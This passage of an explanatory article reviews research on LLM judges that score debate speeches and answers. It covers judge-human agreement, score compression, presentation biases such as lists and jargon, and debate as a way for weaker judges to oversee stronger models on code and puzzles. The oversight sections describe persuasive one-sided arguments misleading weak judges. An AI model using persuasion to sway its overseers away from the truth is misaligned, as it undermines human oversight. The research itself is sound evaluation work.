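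That question is about an overall impression, which is closer to persuasiveness than to logical strength. It doesn't cover whether anything in the speech is true.

The researchers tested 23 judge models in two ways. First, they took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a judge model, and measured agreement on those speeches. This compares a judge with one person at a time, so it avoids the advantage that judges get from pooled ratings. Several judges did as well as a person, and Qwen2.5-72B did better. Second, they compared each judge's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking from the raters' average scores. Larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models tested, did not do well.

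This is the best evidence that judge models can score arguments roughly as people do. The human ratings are also a much stronger reference than those in the study of short arguments, because 15 people rated each speech, while only one worker judged each pair of short arguments.

#### The same ranking with different scores

The best judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave many of them lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B and the human raters both gave the expert speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the raters did. Qwen therefore put the experts 2.5 points ahead of GPT-2, while the raters put them a little over half a point ahead. Other strong judges did much the same, so this was not just one judge being harsh, as one person might be.

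Rank correlations and win counts ignore this difference, but it matters when an evaluator averages scores over several debates. Suppose debater X gives three speeches that both the raters and Qwen score at 4, and one that the raters score at 3.4 and Qwen at 1.5. Debater Y gives four speeches that both score at 3.8. X wins with the raters, by 3.85 to 3.8, but Y wins with Qwen, by 3.8 to 3.4, even though Qwen ranks the speeches in the same order as the raters.

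#### Judging newer debaters

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. The best judge from each of five model families gave these speeches higher scores than the experts' speeches. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because the five judges included Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, which aren't GPT models.

No people rated the new speeches, though, and there are two reasons to be careful with the judges' scores. The experts' speeches are transcripts of recordings, which usually look less tidy on the page than written speeches. Also, the judges had shown agreement with people only on older speeches, where the most advanced language model was GPT-2. A judge that can tell good speeches from GPT-2's may not be able to compare an expert's speech with one from a much better model.

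*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a case where this kind of extrapolation failed. A panel-style judge that had agreed strongly with people about the psychological depth of older stories was used to compare pairs of newer ones. One story in each pair was by a reasoning model, which works through a task before answering. The judge preferred that story in 59 of 60 pairs. People preferred it 55% of the time and disagreed a lot with one another. All five configurations of the judge favored the reasoning model, with average preferences between 87% and 99%, so a vote among them could not have removed the bias.

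The finding about stories may not apply to debate speeches, and no one has shown that the GPT-4.1 result is wrong in the same way. Still, an evaluator who wants to rank current debaters needs human ratings of their speeches.

### When the experts disagree too

Better raters don't always produce a clear reference answer to check a judge model against. In the appeal cases that Suttle and Lillis used, a qualified expert had supported each side, so a judge model can't be marked wrong for agreeing with either.

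Their goal also differs from that of a debate judge. A court should decide the case correctly, even if the side with the better case argued it badly. Suttle and Lillis therefore want a judge that good arguments can persuade but that doesn't simply side with the better advocate. Because they drew the advocates at random, an advocate that won well over half of its cases must have owed some of those wins to its arguments.

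The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The 63% came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, and the order swap suggested that the figure was low mainly because this judge's decisions were close to random. An evaluator who wants a judge that ignores rhetoric would therefore need to check that a hard-to-persuade judge can tell a good argument from a bad one.

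#### Better points or better presentation?

Suttle and Lillis also tried to find out why some advocates won more. In one version, the advocates saw only the facts of the case and the legal question. In the other, they also saw a summary of the arguments that the lawyers made in the real case. If the strong advocates won by thinking of points that the others missed, giving everyone the same summary should have brought their win rates closer together.

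For most judges, the stronger advocate's average win rate differed by less than three percentage points between the two versions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its larger thinking budget, the rate was between 60% and 61% in both.

This suggests that the advocates won mostly through how they developed their points. Developing a point can involve good legal reasoning, such as explaining exactly why an earlier ruling applies to the present case, so the judges may have responded to more than style. The weaker advocates may also have made poor use of the summary. Separating the effects of reasoning and style requires a test that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

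### Rewriting the presentation

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, tries to do that for chatbot answers. Its method, called HUB-J, has three steps:

1. It collects comparisons on which people and the judge model disagreed, and looks for features that the judge seems to like more than people do.
2. It takes comparisons on which they agreed, rewrites an answer to change one of those features, and counts how often the judge's verdict flips.
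3. It uses a regression to estimate the effect of each feature and subtracts it from the judge's preference.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the first step used 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. These were the average reversal rates for five features:

| Feature of the presentation | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
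| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The 28.6% figure is for lists alone, though the article's subheading gives it as the average for all five features. The plain average of the five is about 16%. GPT-4o was more sensitive than most, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts when text was rewritten as a list and 36.6% in a separate test of length. The correction in the third step removed about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias.

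Some of these reversals would probably happen without any bias towards the feature. The second step starts with verdicts that match people's, so random changes in a judge's verdicts can only reduce agreement. If a judge changed 8% of its verdicts after a neutral rewrite that kept the style, the effects of jargon and narrative structure would disappear, while most of the effect of lists would remain. An evaluator who repeats the test should therefore include a neutral rewrite for comparison.

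It is also debatable whether every feature counts as presentation. A debater who explains how a rent subsidy would work, who would run it and what it would cost has a better case than one who only says it is a good idea, so a judge that rewards a focus on implementation may be rewarding substance. Lists more clearly shouldn't count, and neither should markdown formatting, which four of the five judges tested by Soumik strongly preferred. Both are rare in debate speeches, so the results on tone and jargon matter more for debates.

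#### People like good presentation too

HUB-J treats people's choices as the standard and calls a judge biased when its choices differ from theirs. This standard makes sense for measuring persuasiveness or what users like, but it makes less sense for measuring logical strength, because presentation can sway people more than it sways the judge.

*DSArena* (2026) found some evidence of this in reports written by AI systems that analyse data. Three current judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, each agreed with the human voter on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. In 37 of the comparisons, the judges rated one report as more correct and the other as having better figures. Claude chose the more correct report in 25 of these, the other two judges each chose it in 29, and the human voters chose it in 15.

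The judges themselves decided which report in each pair was more correct, so the fact that they tended to prefer it doesn't prove they were right. And 15 of 37 pairs is too close to half to show that people preferred attractive charts to correct analysis. The voters may not have noticed the errors. Either way, a judge that matched these voters more closely would have been a worse judge of correctness by the three judges' standard.

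An evaluator who uses a few hundred human verdicts to statistically correct a panel's scores therefore has to choose raters suited to the quality being measured. A general audience that hears each speech once is a good reference for persuasiveness. Raters judging logical strength need some training and enough time to reread the speeches, which should be shown without formatting. Correcting a logic score with an audience's votes could make it a less accurate measure of logical strength.

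### Does the winner have the truth on its side?

Some researchers study debate for a different purpose. They hope a weak judge can find the right answer to a hard question by listening to two stronger models argue. In that case a good verdict is a correct one, and researchers can check it against an answer key.

The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues held debates about reading passages that only the debaters could see. Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found weaker effects or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage also shrinks on reading passages if the judge can see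 the text. Part of the benefit in the first experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Such quotes help a judge assess factual claims, but that benefit doesn't show that judges can tell good reasoning from bad.

#### Weak judges on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, only the proposer argued.

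The table shows how much better the judge did after a debate than after consultancy, in points out of 100 on two measures.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +14.0 |
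| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +13.1 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before.

#### The objection to macro-F1

The researchers originally reported only macro-F1, and critics objected that this measure could favour debate unfairly. The F1 score for right solutions is

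F1 = 2 × (right solutions accepted) / (all solutions accepted + all right solutions)

The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, with "rejected" in place of "accepted", and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 120/160, or 0.75, for the right solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A judge that tosses a coin can expect 60/110 and 40/90, for a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Neither judge can tell right solutions from wrong ones. The first is correct more often, but the second has the higher macro-F1.

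Judges are more likely to accept the proposer's solution when they see only the proposer's side, so debate could raise macro-F1 just by making their verdicts more evenly split.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because it averages the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, so both ignorant judges score 50%. The criticism of the original measure is correct, but it doesn't overturn the finding. The gains were almost unchanged when the researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, and plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

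#### What this means for a debate panel

The critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer, so it never had to defend something false. Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. In most debates that panels score, each side has to defend its assigned answer, so one may have to argue against the truth as persuasively as it can. The results are therefore better evidence for giving a judge an independent checker than for trusting its choice between two advocates.

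Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Even a judge that gained from debate depended heavily on its critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The problems were probably harder in the cases where the critic was wrong, which would explain some of the drop.

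A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech did as well as one that saw the full exchange, including the rebuttals. Answering the opponent is central to dialectical quality, so a high score for dialectical quality may be weak evidence that the debater is right, at least on problems like these.

In some cases, one-sided argument made judges worse. On the added maths problems, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. This fell to 0.682 when the proposer also argued for the solution (consultancy), and rose to 0.746 when a critic joined (debate). Debate beat consultancy here only because the critic offset the harm from the proposer's arguments.

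Policy questions, such as whether to build a tram line, may not have right answers as programming problems and puzzles do, but most policy debates contain checkable claims, such as how a tram line affected traffic in another city. To test whether the panel checks such claims, an evaluator can replace one correct figure in a speech with an equally plausible false one and give the panel both versions along with the debaters' sources. If the scores stay the same, the panel isn't checking facts, and the evaluator needs to have someone verify the main claims separately before counting a win as evidence for the winning side's answer.
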